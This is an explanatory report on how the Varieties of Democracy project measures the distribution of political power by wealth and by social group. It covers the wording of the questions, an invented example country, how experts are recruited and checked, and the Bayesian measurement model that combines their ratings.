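# Expert-coded indicators of how political power is distributed by wealth and social group

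## What the two indicators ask

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden publishes yearly data on political institutions around the world. Its sixteenth release, v16, came out in March 2026 and covers 182 countries, some as far back as 1789. Many of its 531 indicators concern elections, courts, parliaments and the press, and two concern how political power is distributed within a country. "Power distributed by socioeconomic position" (the wealth indicator) is about how much political power wealthy people have compared with everyone else. "Power distributed by social group" (the group indicator) is about ethnic, religious, regional and similar groups.

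For each indicator, country experts, most of them academics, answer one question by choosing a category from 0 to 4, where a higher number means a more equal distribution of power. A statistical model then turns their answers into one score per country and year. How a score can be interpreted depends first on how V-Dem worded the question and its categories.

### Why V-Dem measures political equality

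Scholars of democracy agree on little beyond the phrase "rule by the people". *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes seven principles of democracy: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian, majoritarian and consensual. Each matters most to some school of thought. V-Dem publishes a summary index for each of the first five, but not for the majoritarian and consensual principles, because it found no defensible way to measure them in full.

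The two indicators belong to the egalitarian principle, which holds that material and other inequalities stop people from using rights they formally have. For example, a tenant farmer and her landlord may each have one vote and the same right to stand for parliament. If she cannot read, cannot take a day off and would lose her lease for voting the wrong way, she is less able to use those rights than he is. In V-Dem's ideal case, all groups are equally able, in practice as well as in law, to take part in politics, hold office, put issues on the agenda and influence policy.

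V-Dem collects ratings of how equal education and health care are, but it also asks about power directly. This is because, according to V-Dem's description, which Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* reproduces, neither protected rights nor an equal distribution of resources is enough to ensure adequate representation. For example, a country could educate everyone equally and still give every ministry to one ethnic group. V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation*, which sets out how the v16 indices fit together, places the wealth and group indicators alongside one on gender in an index of equal access to power.

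A reader who defines democracy solely as competitive elections will not consider either indicator a measure of democracy. V-Dem's approach accommodates that view, since the project publishes every indicator separately and expects users to combine them to suit their own questions.

### Facts and judgments

V-Dem's staff can look up a country's minimum voting age in its electoral law and settle disagreements by checking the statute. V-Dem marks indicators of this kind with the letter A. According to V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, a catalogue entry for version 10 of the data, about half of all indicators record facts obtainable from official documents.

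The wealth and group indicators are type C, meaning that several experts rate how things stand in practice, and no document settles a disagreement between them. For ethnicity, V-Dem has both an A and a C indicator. The A indicator records whether the law bars people of some ethnicity, race, religion or language from standing for office. A country may have no such bar and still go fifty years without a minister from its largest minority, which the group indicator, type C, is meant to cover.

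Some expert judgments are close to factual. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on educational equality whose lowest category applies when at least 75 percent of children receive schooling so poor that it undermines their ability to exercise their rights as adults. An expert with excellent records could estimate that percentage fairly closely. The wealth question contains no numbers. Its categories use phrases such as "little say" and "some degree of influence", and no amount of data can determine which phrase applies. Two experts who know the same things about a country can still interpret the phrases differently, so V-Dem gathers several ratings and models the differences between raters.

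The five categories also form an ordinal scale. A 3 stands for more equality than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

### What experts are to count as political power

Both questions sit in a survey on political equality, and the survey opens with a definition. Political equality is the extent to which members of a polity have equal political power, and the comparison is between identifiable groups within the population. Since nobody can observe power directly, Coppedge and colleagues give the experts six signs from which to infer it. A group has power to the extent that its members

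- take an active part in politics, for example by voting;
- are involved in civil society organizations, such as unions and associations;
- secure representation in government;
- can set the political agenda;
- influence political decisions;
- influence how officials carry those decisions out.

This definition is broad, and part of it is hard to apply. Voting, membership and representation leave public evidence, such as turnout by income, the size of unions and the names of ministers, but influence over the agenda and over decisions often doesn't. If parliament never debates a land tax, landowners may have blocked it or hardly anyone may have wanted it, and an expert has to know the country well to tell which.

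V-Dem acknowledges that the signs may be mixed and asks experts for an overall answer that takes every aspect into account, but it doesn't tell them how much weight to give each one. Suppose that poor citizens vote as often as rich ones and belong to large unions, while every tax law follows the wishes of a few party donors. Two experts could agree on all these facts and follow the instructions, yet give different answers. An expert who goes through the list item by item would find a fair amount of equality, while one who thinks power is ultimately about decisions would find very little.

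The indicators do not count the difference in power between people who hold positions in the state and ordinary citizens, which the introduction calls an "inevitable differentiation in power." This exclusion makes sense because every large society has rulers, and none could reach the top of a scale that penalized having them. A country is therefore not marked down because its prime minister has power over a farmer, but it is marked down if every prime minister comes from a landowning family or governs as such families wish. The exception covers only positions within the state, so the great influence of a newspaper owner who holds no office still counts as power held by the wealthy.

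Setting the rulers aside leaves it unclear how experts should rate a country where everyone else is equally powerless. In a one-party state where neither the rich nor the poor have any say in what the party leadership does, one expert might reason that the wealthy have no more power than the poor and choose the top category of the wealth indicator. Another might choose a category near the bottom because the poor have no influence and the party leaders live like the wealthy. V-Dem's questions on freedom of movement explicitly allow experts to give a country the lowest rating even if men and women there have equally little freedom, but the political equality survey has no comparable instruction.

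### The wealth indicator

The question is "Is political power distributed according to socioeconomic position?" A plain yes corresponds to a low number. In the clarification that follows, V-Dem grants that all societies have some inequality of wealth and income and that some have a great deal more than others. Experts are not to rate that inequality. They are to rate "the extent to which wealth and income translates into political power". The five answers, largely in paraphrase, are these:

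- **0:** Wealthy people have "a virtual monopoly" on political power. Everyone else has almost no influence.
- **1:** Wealthy people have "a dominant hold" on power. People of average income have little say and poorer people practically none.
- **2:** Wealthy people have "a very strong hold" on power. Others have some influence, but only over matters that wealthy people care less about.
- **3:** Wealthy people have more power than others, though people of average income have nearly as much and poor people have a significant amount.
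- **4:** Wealth brings no additional power, and economic groups are roughly equal politically.

The wording did not change between the 2021 and 2025 editions of V-Dem's codebook. WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*, an entry in an online reference work hosted at the University of Bremen, quotes the same five categories from the 2021 edition. A rewritten question therefore cannot explain any change in a country's score between those two editions.

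Unequal wealth and unequal power are easy to confuse. In one country the richest tenth might own 70 percent of all wealth but face strong unions and strict limits on political donations. In another they might own 40 percent and pay for every party's campaign. Under V-Dem's instructions, the first country may deserve the higher rating, even though its wealth is more unequal. Researchers need experts to keep the two separate. *Poor and Powerless* (2018), for example, uses data on up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011 to examine whether rich people have more political power where income inequality is high. If experts marked a country down because it had slums next to villas, such a study would partly be comparing inequality with itself.

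The clarification and the answer categories also describe slightly different things. The clarification is about how readily money turns into influence, while the categories are about how much power each economic group ends up with. Suppose that everyone's political influence in a country is exactly proportional to their wealth. If the richest tenth's share of wealth grows from half to four fifths, their share of power also grows from half to four fifths. Money still turns into influence at the same rate, so an expert who follows the clarification closely has no reason to change the rating, but one who compares the new situation with the categories has good reason to lower it. The second reading seems more natural, since experts choose from the categories, but the text does not settle which reading is correct.

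The answer categories treat "wealthy people" as a single class. V-Dem gives no cutoff, so one expert may have the top tenth in mind and another a few hundred families. The categories also don't describe how power is distributed among the wealthy. If a country's thousand richest people lost their influence to the ten richest, and everyone else had as much say as before, the correct answer would not change. It also would not change if power passed from the wealthy in general to the few of them who control advanced AI.

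The class is also narrower than the indicator's name suggests. The clarification and the categories mention only wealth and income, although "socioeconomic position" might also include occupation or education. In a separate V-Dem survey on exclusion, Coppedge and colleagues define socioeconomic position by wealth, occupation or other economic circumstances such as owning property. An expert using that wider definition could count the standing of senior engineers or army officers who are not especially rich, though the wording of the wealth question does not cover it.

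The steps on the scale are unequal. At 0, most people have "almost no influence", and at 1, average earners have "little say" and the poor practically none, a small difference that is hard to detect in any real country. The step from 2 to 3 is far larger. At 2, ordinary people get their way only on matters of minor interest to the wealthy, and at 3, people of average income are nearly as powerful as the rich. Many conceivable countries lie in between. For example, average earners might win a third of the fights over taxes and banking that the wealthy care about most, which is too much influence for a 2 and too little for a 3. Category 3 also combines two conditions that need not occur together, since a comfortable middle class may be almost as powerful as the rich while the poor have no influence.

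The scale's five sentences are broadly phrased partly because V-Dem applies them both to monarchies of the 1790s in which only men of property could vote and to present-day welfare states.

### The group indicator

The second question is "Is political power distributed according to social groups?" V-Dem defines a social group by caste, ethnicity, language, race, region, religion or a combination of these. It excludes identities that rest on sexual orientation or socioeconomic status, so "the rich" cannot be a social group. Beyond this the definition depends on the place and the time. Groups may overlap, so that one person belongs to several, and what makes a group count is that the people living in the society understand it to be different in a way that could matter for politics. The answers are:

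- **0:** One social group, a minority of the population, monopolizes political power.
- **1:** Several groups that together make up a minority monopolize power.
- **2:** Several groups that together make up a majority monopolize power.
- **3:** All groups have some power, though some have more than others. Alternatively, groups take turns, with one of them controlling much of the power for a time, and every significant group gets its turn.
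- **4:** All groups have roughly equal power, or the country has no strong differences between groups and group identity is irrelevant to politics.

For scores 0, 1 and 2, the monopoly must also be institutionalized, which V-Dem defines as not changing often. Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups (central estimate)* (2026) uses the 2025 codebook's wording of the question for the v16 data, and WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by social group* has the same categories from 2021.

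Each step on the wealth scale is at least meant to reflect a difference in the amount of power. The steps on the group scale measure different things. Ratings of 0 and 1 differ in whether one group or several are in control, and ratings of 1 and 2 differ in those groups' combined share of the population. Only the step from 2 to 3 marks the end of the monopoly. The rating can therefore change when the distribution of power does not. If two allied groups hold all the power in a country and make up 48 percent of its people, the correct rating is 1. If emigration among the excluded raises the allies' share to 52 percent, the correct rating becomes 2, which is more equal, although the same groups still hold all the power. The rating can also stay the same when the excluded share of the population differs greatly. A ruling majority coalition gets a 2 whether it shuts out 5 percent of the population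 or 45 percent.

The scale also lacks a category for a single group that forms a majority and keeps all power to itself, because a 0 requires a minority and a 2 requires several groups. An expert would probably choose 2, since the majority condition seems more important, but would have to ignore the requirement for several groups. Counting groups is also difficult. Outsiders may see one ruling people where its members distinguish five clans, and the choice between a 0 and a 1 then depends on whose description the expert adopts. V-Dem's definition suggests using the view of the people who live there, but they may disagree with one another.

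Category 3 includes countries where groups alternate in power. A country where one group holds nearly all political power this year may therefore deserve a 3 if another group held it five years ago and can expect to hold it again. An expert rating a single year has to judge whether a takeover is part of a cycle or the start of permanent control. The evidence from the first year or two will often fit either, and because a monopoly must be institutionalized to count as one, a cautious expert can reasonably wait before lowering the rating.

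The top category, 4, covers two kinds of country. In one, strong and distinct groups have reached equality, perhaps through a constitution that guarantees each of them a veto. In the other, nearly everyone has the same language, religion and ethnicity, and the question hardly arises. A homogeneous country ruled by a small clique can therefore get a 4, because the clique is not a social group and the survey's introduction sets aside the gap between rulers and ruled. A high rating on the group indicator means that group identity does not determine who has power, though very few people may have any.

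V-Dem asks similar questions about gender and about urban or rural location, each with its own scale. Another question, on sexual orientation, tells experts to compare power per person, relative to each group's share of the population. The wealth and group questions lack this instruction, which would have been useful there too. Suppose three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the population. If "roughly equal political power" means that each group as a whole has the same amount, then each has a third, and a member of the smallest group has six times the power of a member of the largest. If it means equality per person, the smallest group has a tenth of the power and could lose every vote. Most experts presumably apply something like the per-person reading to wealth, since nobody expects the richest 1 percent to have as much power as the other 99 percent. Their reading is harder to guess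 for ethnic or religious groups, because power-sharing arrangements often deliberately give small groups more than their share.

### One country on both scales

An invented country, Kelmark, helps to distinguish the two questions. Its eight million people belong to three language groups, one on the plains (55 percent), one in the hills (30 percent) and one on the coast (15 percent). The proportions of rich and poor are similar in all three. An expert who checks Kelmark against V-Dem's six signs finds the following.

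| Sign of power | Wealthy people and others | The three language groups |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in politics | Turnout is about the same at all incomes | Turnout is about the same in all three |
| Civil society | Business associations are strong, tenants' and workers' groups weak | Each group has strong associations |
| Representation | Nearly all members of parliament come from a few hundred rich families | Seats and ministries match population |
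| Agenda | A land tax never comes to a vote | Any group can force a debate |
| Decisions | Rich families prevail on tax, land and banking, while others have a say on schools and local roads | Laws on language and region need the consent of all three |
| Carrying out decisions | Inspectors leave large estates alone | Officials come from all three groups |

Kelmark fits a 2 on the wealth indicator, because people outside the rich families have influence only over matters that those families care little about. The rich families who rule Kelmark come from three language groups, so it fits a 4 on the group indicator, or a 3 if the expert thinks that the plains group has a slight advantage from its size.

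One rating can also change without the other. Suppose parliament introduces public funding for election campaigns, and tenants and workers form a party that soon gets its way on rents and then on the land tax. The wealth rating might rise to 3 while the group rating stays the same. Now suppose instead that the rich families of the plains and the hills agree to shut coastal people out of parliament and the civil service permanently. The plains and hill groups, which make up 85 percent of the population, now monopolize power, so the group rating falls to 2. The wealth rating need not change, because rich families prevail on the same matters as before.

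The case is less clear if almost all of Kelmark's rich families come from the plains. Their hold on parliament then gives power to both the wealthy and one language group, and an expert may lower both ratings because of this one fact. Experts have to judge whether a poor family on the coast is powerless because it is poor or because it is coastal, and V-Dem gives no method for separating the two effects. In countries where class and ethnicity largely coincide, the indicators will tend to move together for this reason alone.

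### The country as the unit

Every rating applies to a country, a word V-Dem uses loosely for any large and fairly well-defined political unit that has at least some sovereignty or is governed as a separate unit. This includes colonies as well as independent states. Eritrea, for instance, has a continuous series that covers it as an Italian colony, a British-administered territory, a part of Ethiopia and then an independent state. Coppedge and colleagues explain in a footnote that they do not measure democracy in very small communities, such as school boards, municipalities and corporations. They also exclude transnational movements, where it is unclear who belongs to the political community, and global bodies such as the United Nations. They add that the idea of democracy may well apply in all these places, but that measuring it there may take different methods.

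Koenig-Archibugi (2020), an admirer of the project, criticizes this choice in *Who Are the People?* He argues that V-Dem pays close attention to how the people rule and far too little to who the people are. His main example is colonial rule. Users of V-Dem's data can lower a colony's democracy score because another country controls it, but they cannot lower the controlling country's score for that control. This is a serious omission under several theories of democracy. One is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose fundamental interests a decision affects, wherever they live. Koenig-Archibugi would keep states as V-Dem's unit, which he also uses himself, but would like additional indicators so that users could apply whichever theory they hold.

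His argument applies to the wealth and group indicators because both compare groups within one country's population. If two countries were each perfectly equal internally, but the larger dictated the laws of the smaller, both could still receive a 4 if the questions are read literally. Our World in Data computes a world average for the group indicator by averaging the countries' values, with or without population weights, and either method would also give this pair a 4. The unweighted average describes how equal the typical country is, and the weighted average describes the country of the typical person. Neither measures inequality of power between countries.

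The ratings can also miss the influence of companies that operate across borders. V-Dem has a separate question on whether a state is free from other states' control over its domestic policy, but its clarification excludes restrictions that come from international markets or transnational corporations. A foreign company that gets a government to rewrite its laws therefore does not change that rating. It can lower the wealth rating only if an expert counts the company's influence as power held by the country's own wealthy people.

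## How country experts are chosen and how they rate

Because the two questions leave so much to judgment, a country's score depends partly on whom V-Dem asks. More than 5,000 people have rated countries for the project. Most cover a single country and only some of V-Dem's fifteen or so surveys, each on a theme such as elections, the courts or the media. *Organization and Management* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) names John Gerring, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as the project manager for political equality, the theme that includes the wealth and group questions. It also describes a 2011 pilot study of twelve countries, from which the team concluded that it needed more experts per question and a better way to check them for bias.

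### Finding the experts

For the first round of ratings, V-Dem's regional managers, most of them professors working in the region, helped to compile lists of 100 to 200 possible experts per country. Names now come from V-Dem's staff, its academic contacts and its existing experts, and between 2019 and 2025 the project often published open calls as well. According to Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, V-Dem has considered over 30,000 people in all. It judges them by five criteria:

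- They know the subject of the survey. An advanced degree, a list of publications or a position such as senior judge or respected journalist usually shows this.
- They have a connection to the country. At least three of every five experts on a survey should be nationals or permanent residents.
- They are willing to give the survey time and careful thought.
- They are impartial.
- As a group, the experts on a country come from different professions and institutions.

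V-Dem has a rule on using local experts, partly to avoid a Western or Northern bias. It makes exceptions for a few countries where it can't find qualified people who are independent of the government, or where taking part could endanger them. Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, put the share of experts who are nationals or residents at more than 64 percent, and the v16 documents give about two thirds, so the project meets its rule on average.

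To keep its experts impartial, V-Dem avoids anyone who speaks for a party or an ideology, or who might depend on powerful people because of threats or money. A close association, past or present, with a political party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank disqualifies a candidate. Where impartial people are hard to find, V-Dem looks for experts whose views differ from one another's. The disqualifying ties that V-Dem names are all political, although an economist whose institute relies on a banker's donations arguably depends on a powerful person too. For the wealth indicator, a tie to a rich family could matter as much as a tie to a party.

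V-Dem aims for at least five experts for every question, country and year. It usually recruits seven or more per survey because some never start or finish, and for v16 it averaged 5.1 per country and survey. An average so close to the target suggests that a fair number of countries have fewer than five. Coppedge and colleagues say this happens mainly in small countries that few scholars study, where one person sometimes fills in every survey. For the years before 1900, V-Dem generally relies on one or two historians per country.

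V-Dem doesn't publish the names of its experts on the present and recent past, and it won't confirm or deny that a particular person took part. One reason is that some governments might punish experts or their relatives, and nobody can predict which others will become repressive later. Another is that aid agencies and international organizations use the data, which gives governments a motive to pressure experts. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* also cites European data protection law.

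Outsiders therefore can't check whether the people who rate a country meet the five criteria, but they can check the ratings. According to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), the project publishes individual experts' answers to 273 indicators, along with an estimate of each expert's reliability.

### Filling in the survey

An expert logs in to an online form with a random username and answers each question for many years of a country's history. Those who joined in the first round, in 2012 and 2013, rated every year from 1900 to 2012. Experts who stay with the project add the latest year at each annual update and can also correct their earlier ratings. If an expert learns in 2026 that a few donors wrote the tax law of 2019, he or she can lower the wealth rating from 2019 onward, and the scores for those years will change in the next release.

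Experts state how confident they are in each rating on a scale that runs up to 100. The form describes what several points on this scale mean, and the statistical model takes the confidence figure into account. Experts give only one figure for the wealth question, even though they may be surer of some parts of their answer than others. For example, an expert may be certain that nearly every minister is rich but have little idea who kept a land tax off the agenda. Experts can explain such doubts in a comment box at the end of each section.

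About 81 percent of experts use the English version of the form, and the rest use French, Spanish or Russian. Most experts are not native English speakers, so many have to distinguish "a dominant hold" on power (a 1 on the wealth indicator) from "a very strong hold" (a 2) in a second language or in translation. V-Dem pays them a small sum per survey, far less than they could earn elsewhere in the same time.

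Experts may ask V-Dem's staff to clarify the procedure, but they work alone and don't discuss their ratings with the staff or with one another. Some other methods bring experts together until they agree. V-Dem prefers to preserve disagreement because it shows how uncertain a score is. If five experts met, a senior professor might persuade the other four to give a 3, and the score would then look more certain than any of them had been beforehand.

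The form also has a "click and drag" function that lets an expert apply one rating to many years at once. Suppose an expert on Kelmark, the invented country whose rich families always prevail on land and banking, decides that this has been so since 1950. She can choose a 2 for that year and drag it to 2025, which adds 76 yearly ratings to the database based on one judgment. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, consider it self-evident that experts judge whole periods in this way, but they can't tell how often, because the form doesn't record when experts use the function.

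This habit suits institutions that stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, as after a coup, better than those that change gradually. If the influence of the wealthy grows a little every year, an expert has no obvious year in which to end one period and begin another.

### Making experts comparable

Suppose every expert on Kelmark gives it a 2 and every expert on a neighboring country gives that country a 3. Power may be more equal in the neighboring country, or its experts may be more generous. V-Dem uses the term "differential item functioning" for consistent differences in how people apply the same categories. These ratings alone can't separate the two explanations, so the project collects three further kinds of rating, which the model uses to estimate how strict each expert is.

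The most demanding cross-country ratings come from bridge coders, who complete the same surveys for a second country, and sometimes more, over the same long period. If a bridge coder gives both Kelmark and its neighbor a 2, the gap between the scores from the two countries' own experts looks more like a difference in standards than a real difference between the countries. *Methodology* gives the number of bridge coders as about 600, or 12 percent of all experts, in one passage and about 700 in another. They rate 2.5 countries on average.

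V-Dem at first encouraged bridge coders to choose countries with very different histories, because experts who use the whole scale reveal more about how they apply it. It now directs them to countries with few bridge coders. Many experts refuse because they don't feel able to judge a country other than their own. Their reluctance is reasonable on the wealth question, where a rating may depend on knowing which families finance which party.

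Lateral coding, V-Dem's term for rating several countries for one year, takes much less work. About 350 experts did this, mostly for January 1, 2012, and covered an average of 5.5 countries each. Some of them rated a country quite differently from the experts who had covered it over a long period, which could make its score jump in 2012. Since v10, V-Dem has therefore used lateral ratings only to learn how experts apply the scale, not as direct input to a country's score.

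Anchoring vignettes require no knowledge of any real country. Each is a short description of an imaginary one, without a name or a date, and many experts rate the same text. The following example for the wealth indicator is invented and does not come from V-Dem:

> In Country A, people at all income levels vote at similar rates. Wealthy people pay for most election campaigns, and most members of parliament come from wealthy families. Governments usually follow the wishes of wealthy people on taxes and banking. But in some years, unions and associations of people with average incomes have won important changes to tax law that wealthy people opposed. Poorer people have their own small party, which has won better public housing but has little influence on other matters.

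The description falls between a 2 and a 3, so a strict expert will choose 2 and a generous one 3. Pemstein and colleagues say that V-Dem tries to write vignettes about borderline cases like this one. If the wealthy in Country A never lost a vote on anything important, nearly everyone would choose a 2 or lower, and V-Dem would learn little about where each expert switches from a 2 to a 3.

V-Dem began with 116 vignettes for 31 questions and gave them to 599 experts in its 2015–2016 update. It later added vignettes for essentially all the questions that experts answer. Experts may decline to take part, but the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80 percent. Those who take part usually see vignettes for a random fifth of the questions they have answered. After each update, V-Dem rewrites the vignettes that experts rank in inconsistent order. In 2018 it replaced about a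 fifth of them.

A vignette gives every expert the same facts, which helps in comparing their standards but can't show how they would discover those facts. Two experts may both give Country A a 2 and still rate a real country differently because only one of them knows that its bankers draft the tax laws. When a question concerns influence that people often exercise in private, differences in experts' knowledge may matter as much as differences in their strictness.

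### Experts who leave and experts who join

Some experts stop after a few years, and V-Dem replaces them. Before v10, newcomers generally rated only the years from 2005 onward. They overlapped with the first group for several years, but they had not rated a whole century and so might have had other comparisons in mind. For example, an expert who has just rated a country's landlords in 1900 may find its billionaires of 2015 more restrained than an expert who starts in 2005 would.

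Since v10, V-Dem has therefore asked newcomers to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Pemstein and colleagues find that newcomers who do so rate the overlapping years more like the first group than earlier newcomers did. V-Dem uses the ratings for these five years to learn how newcomers apply the scale. It tries to keep those ratings out of the countries' scores but has failed at least once. According to V-Dem's *cautionary notes* to an earlier release, test ratings of this kind had entered the data for eight countries, including Iraq and Uruguay, in the political equality survey and ten others. V-Dem noticed too late to remove them, though it considered the effect minor.

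Between 1,200 and 1,700 experts are active in each update, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 5.1 per survey. If five experts completed each of the fifteen surveys for 182 countries, they would complete 13,650 surveys in total, or at least eight per active expert. Yet Coppedge and colleagues say that very few people are expert in more than four of the topics. Perhaps the average includes people who did not rate the latest year. Otherwise, many experts must be rating subjects outside their main field, and some who rate the power of the wealthy may mainly study something else, such as courts or elections.

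### The yearly check

After each update V-Dem looks for experts whose ratings seem careless or manipulated. Since v13 an algorithm has predicted what each expert would say about the latest year, based on that person's earlier ratings and on what others say about the same country. Large deviations attract attention. V-Dem also searches for particular patterns:

- The same rating for every year on many questions, where other experts see change.
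- Sequences of numbers that repeat.
- Large revisions of past years that all go in one direction and that other experts on the country don't share.
- Sudden jumps across many questions in the latest years.

For the revisions and for the jumps, staff typically examine less than 1 percent of active experts, or at most about 17 people. They strongly presume that the expert is right and look for events that could explain the ratings, such as a coup or a rapid transition to democracy. If they find none, they reassess the expert against the five recruitment criteria. After such reassessments, the project's leaders have given zero weight to all of a person's ratings for fewer than a dozen people in ten years.

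V-Dem very rarely discards an unusual opinion, and its search for experts whose ratings jump across many questions would not flag someone who lowers only the wealth rating. Still, an expert who notices a real change before anyone else will at first look much like one who has become careless. Staff can find evidence to support the expert's ratings if the change is a coup, but they may find nothing comparable if rich donors have slowly gained influence.

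### Who the experts are

Three quarters of the experts have a PhD, and about 30 percent are women, fewer than Coppedge and colleagues say they would have liked. Roughly 70 percent work for a university, though *Methodology* elsewhere describes about 85 percent as academics, a figure that may include people at other research institutes.

Every expert also completes a questionnaire on personal characteristics such as sex, age, country of origin, education and employment. In it, they describe what they understand by democracy and how democratic they consider several countries, including the one they rate. Coppedge and colleagues tested extensively whether such traits predict the ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts rating more harshly than foreign ones.

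Domestic experts may give lower ratings than foreign experts because they know about abuses that foreigners miss, in which case their ratings are more accurate. Another possibility is that they hold their own country to a higher standard and so choose a lower category for the same facts. The distinction matters for the wealth indicator because V-Dem's methods for comparing standards should correct for differences in standards but not in knowledge. Coppedge and colleagues report the result for V-Dem's ratings in general, so the gap on the wealth question could be larger or smaller.

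Any other effects of the experts' background on their view of the wealthy are conjecture. People with doctorates and university posts are seldom among the richest or the poorest in their country. They may overestimate how much say people with average incomes have, because ministers consult professors more often than they consult most workers. They may also be unusually critical of wealth and overestimate its influence. The impartiality rule could also have a drawback, because it excludes former party officials, who may have seen at first hand what donors ask for and receive.

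These tendencies could partly cancel out, but comparing experts with each other won't reveal a tendency that most of them share. If five professors all underestimate the influence of the wealthy, their agreement will look like reliable evidence. V-Dem's tests can detect the effect of a trait only where experts differ in it. The traits that Coppedge and colleagues give as examples don't include income or family background, which seem especially relevant to this question.

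V-Dem releases a few of its experts' questionnaire answers with their individual ratings. If those answers include employment, researchers could compare how professors and other experts rate the power of the wealthy in the same country and year. A consistent gap would suggest that profession affects the wealth indicator, even though it has no consistent effect on V-Dem's ratings as a whole.

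## How separate ratings become one score

V-Dem combines the experts' ratings using a model from item response theory, a set of methods that education researchers use to score tests. From students' right and wrong answers, such a model estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is. V-Dem's version estimates how equally each country distributes power in each year, along with how strict and how reliable each expert is. A simple average would treat all experts as equally strict and equally well informed, and it would assume that the categories are evenly spaced. If four experts gave Kelmark a 2 on the wealth indicator for 2025 and a fifth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.2, regardless of how strict or reliable each expert was.

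Pemstein and colleagues fit the model separately to each of more than 200 indicators, so the same expert can count as reliable on courts but unreliable on the power of the wealthy.

### From a perception to a category

The model assumes that every country has a latent score in every year, which is a position on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Zero is roughly the average across all countries and years, and a higher score on the wealth indicator means that power is more equal. An expert perceives this score with some error, perhaps because he or she has overlooked a fact or trusted a poor source:

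> perception = latent score + error

The model assumes that each expert's errors are random and that the expert's perceptions are right on average. The typical size of the errors, the standard deviation σ, differs from expert to expert.

The expert then uses four personal thresholds to turn the perception into a rating from 0 to 4. A perception between the second and third thresholds becomes a 2, and one just above the third becomes a 3. Strict experts have high thresholds, so power in a country has to be more equal before they give the country a 3.

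An expert gives a certain rating when the perception lies above the threshold below that category but not above the next one. The probability that the perception falls below a threshold τ is the probability that the error is smaller than τ − z, where z is the latent score. For normally distributed errors, this is Φ((τ − z)/σ). Pemstein and colleagues write β for 1/σ and γ for τ/σ, which turns the expression into Φ(γ − βz). Subtracting the value for the lower threshold from the value for the upper one gives the probability of a rating. With the categories numbered from 0 to 4, the formula for one expert rating one country in one year is

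> Pr(y = k) = Φ(γₖ₊₁ − βz) − Φ(γₖ − βz)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **y** is the expert's rating, and **k** is the category in question, from 0 to 4.
- **z** is the country's latent score in that year.
- **β** is the expert's reliability. A large β means small errors. If β is close to zero, the rating has almost nothing to do with the latent score.
- **γ₁** to **γ₄** are the expert's thresholds divided by σ. The first separates a 0 from a 1, and the last separates a 3 from a 4. To cover the two end categories, γ₀ is minus infinity and γ₅ is plus infinity.
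- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is no greater than x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

### Reliable and unreliable experts

Suppose that two experts on Kelmark both have γ values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One has a reliability of 1 and the other of 0.3. Kelmark's latent score on the wealth indicator is 0.2, which lies in the middle category. Its rich families then also take over the decisions on schools and local roads that they used to leave to others, and the latent score falls to −0.8. The formula gives these probabilities for each rating, in percent and rounded:

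| Reliability (β) | Latent score (z) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 38 | 29 | 10 | 24 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 24 | 38 | 29 | 9 | 1 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 23 | 38 | 26 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 10 | 29 | 37 | 19 | 4 | 40 |

The probability of answering 1 or lower rises from 24 to 62 percent for the first expert, who is more reliable, and from 29 to 40 percent for the second, whose most likely answer remains 2. Even the first expert has a 38 percent chance of giving a 2 or higher after the change.

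A low rating from the first expert is also better evidence of the fall, because it is about 2.6 times as likely after the fall as before it, compared with 1.4 times for the second expert. If five experts like the first all answered 1 or lower, and their errors were independent, their answers would be over 100 times as likely after the fall as before it. For five experts like the second, the ratio would be about 5.

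The model estimates reliability by comparing experts who rated the same countries and years. If an expert's ratings are always one category below everyone else's but rise and fall at the same times, the model attributes the difference to high thresholds, and the expert can still have a high β. If an expert's ratings rise and fall at different times from everyone else's, the model attributes this to random error and estimates a low β. This method assumes that experts are right on average once the model has adjusted for their strictness. An expert who correctly notices a change that all the others miss would therefore seem less reliable than the others.

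### The starting assumptions

With only about five ratings per country and year, V-Dem can't estimate each expert's thresholds and reliability from the ratings alone. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about plausible values, called priors, and revises them using the ratings.

The model assumes that an expert's thresholds resemble those of other experts on the same country. Each threshold is drawn from a normal distribution around the average for that country's experts, and that average is drawn from another distribution around the world average, which can lie almost anywhere. Both distributions have a spread of 0.2. Pemstein and colleagues call this figure a variance in a footnote, but their program code uses it as a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, about two thirds of the experts on a country have their first threshold within 0.2 of the country average.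 That is small compared with the gap of 1.0 between neighboring thresholds in the Kelmark example.

The assumption lets V-Dem learn more from its few bridge coders, who rate a second country over many years. Suppose that one Kelmark expert also rates the neighboring country and is stricter than that country's own experts. The model then raises its estimate of that expert's thresholds and, to a lesser degree, those of everyone else who specializes in Kelmark. Pemstein and colleagues describe a spread of 0.2 as a compromise. With a very large spread, experts could differ without limit and a bridge coder's ratings would reveal little about colleagues, while with a spread of zero the model could not correct for strictness at all. They chose 0.2 after much experimentation and concede that it is somewhat arbitrary.

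The prior for an expert's reliability, β, is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off at zero. A negative β would mean that an expert gives higher ratings when power is less equal. Pemstein and colleagues rule this out because they expect all experts to know "which direction is up". That is a fair assumption for most indicators, but the direction is easier to get wrong on the wealth question, where "yes" corresponds to a low number. An expert who reversed the scale would get a β near zero and so have little effect on the score.

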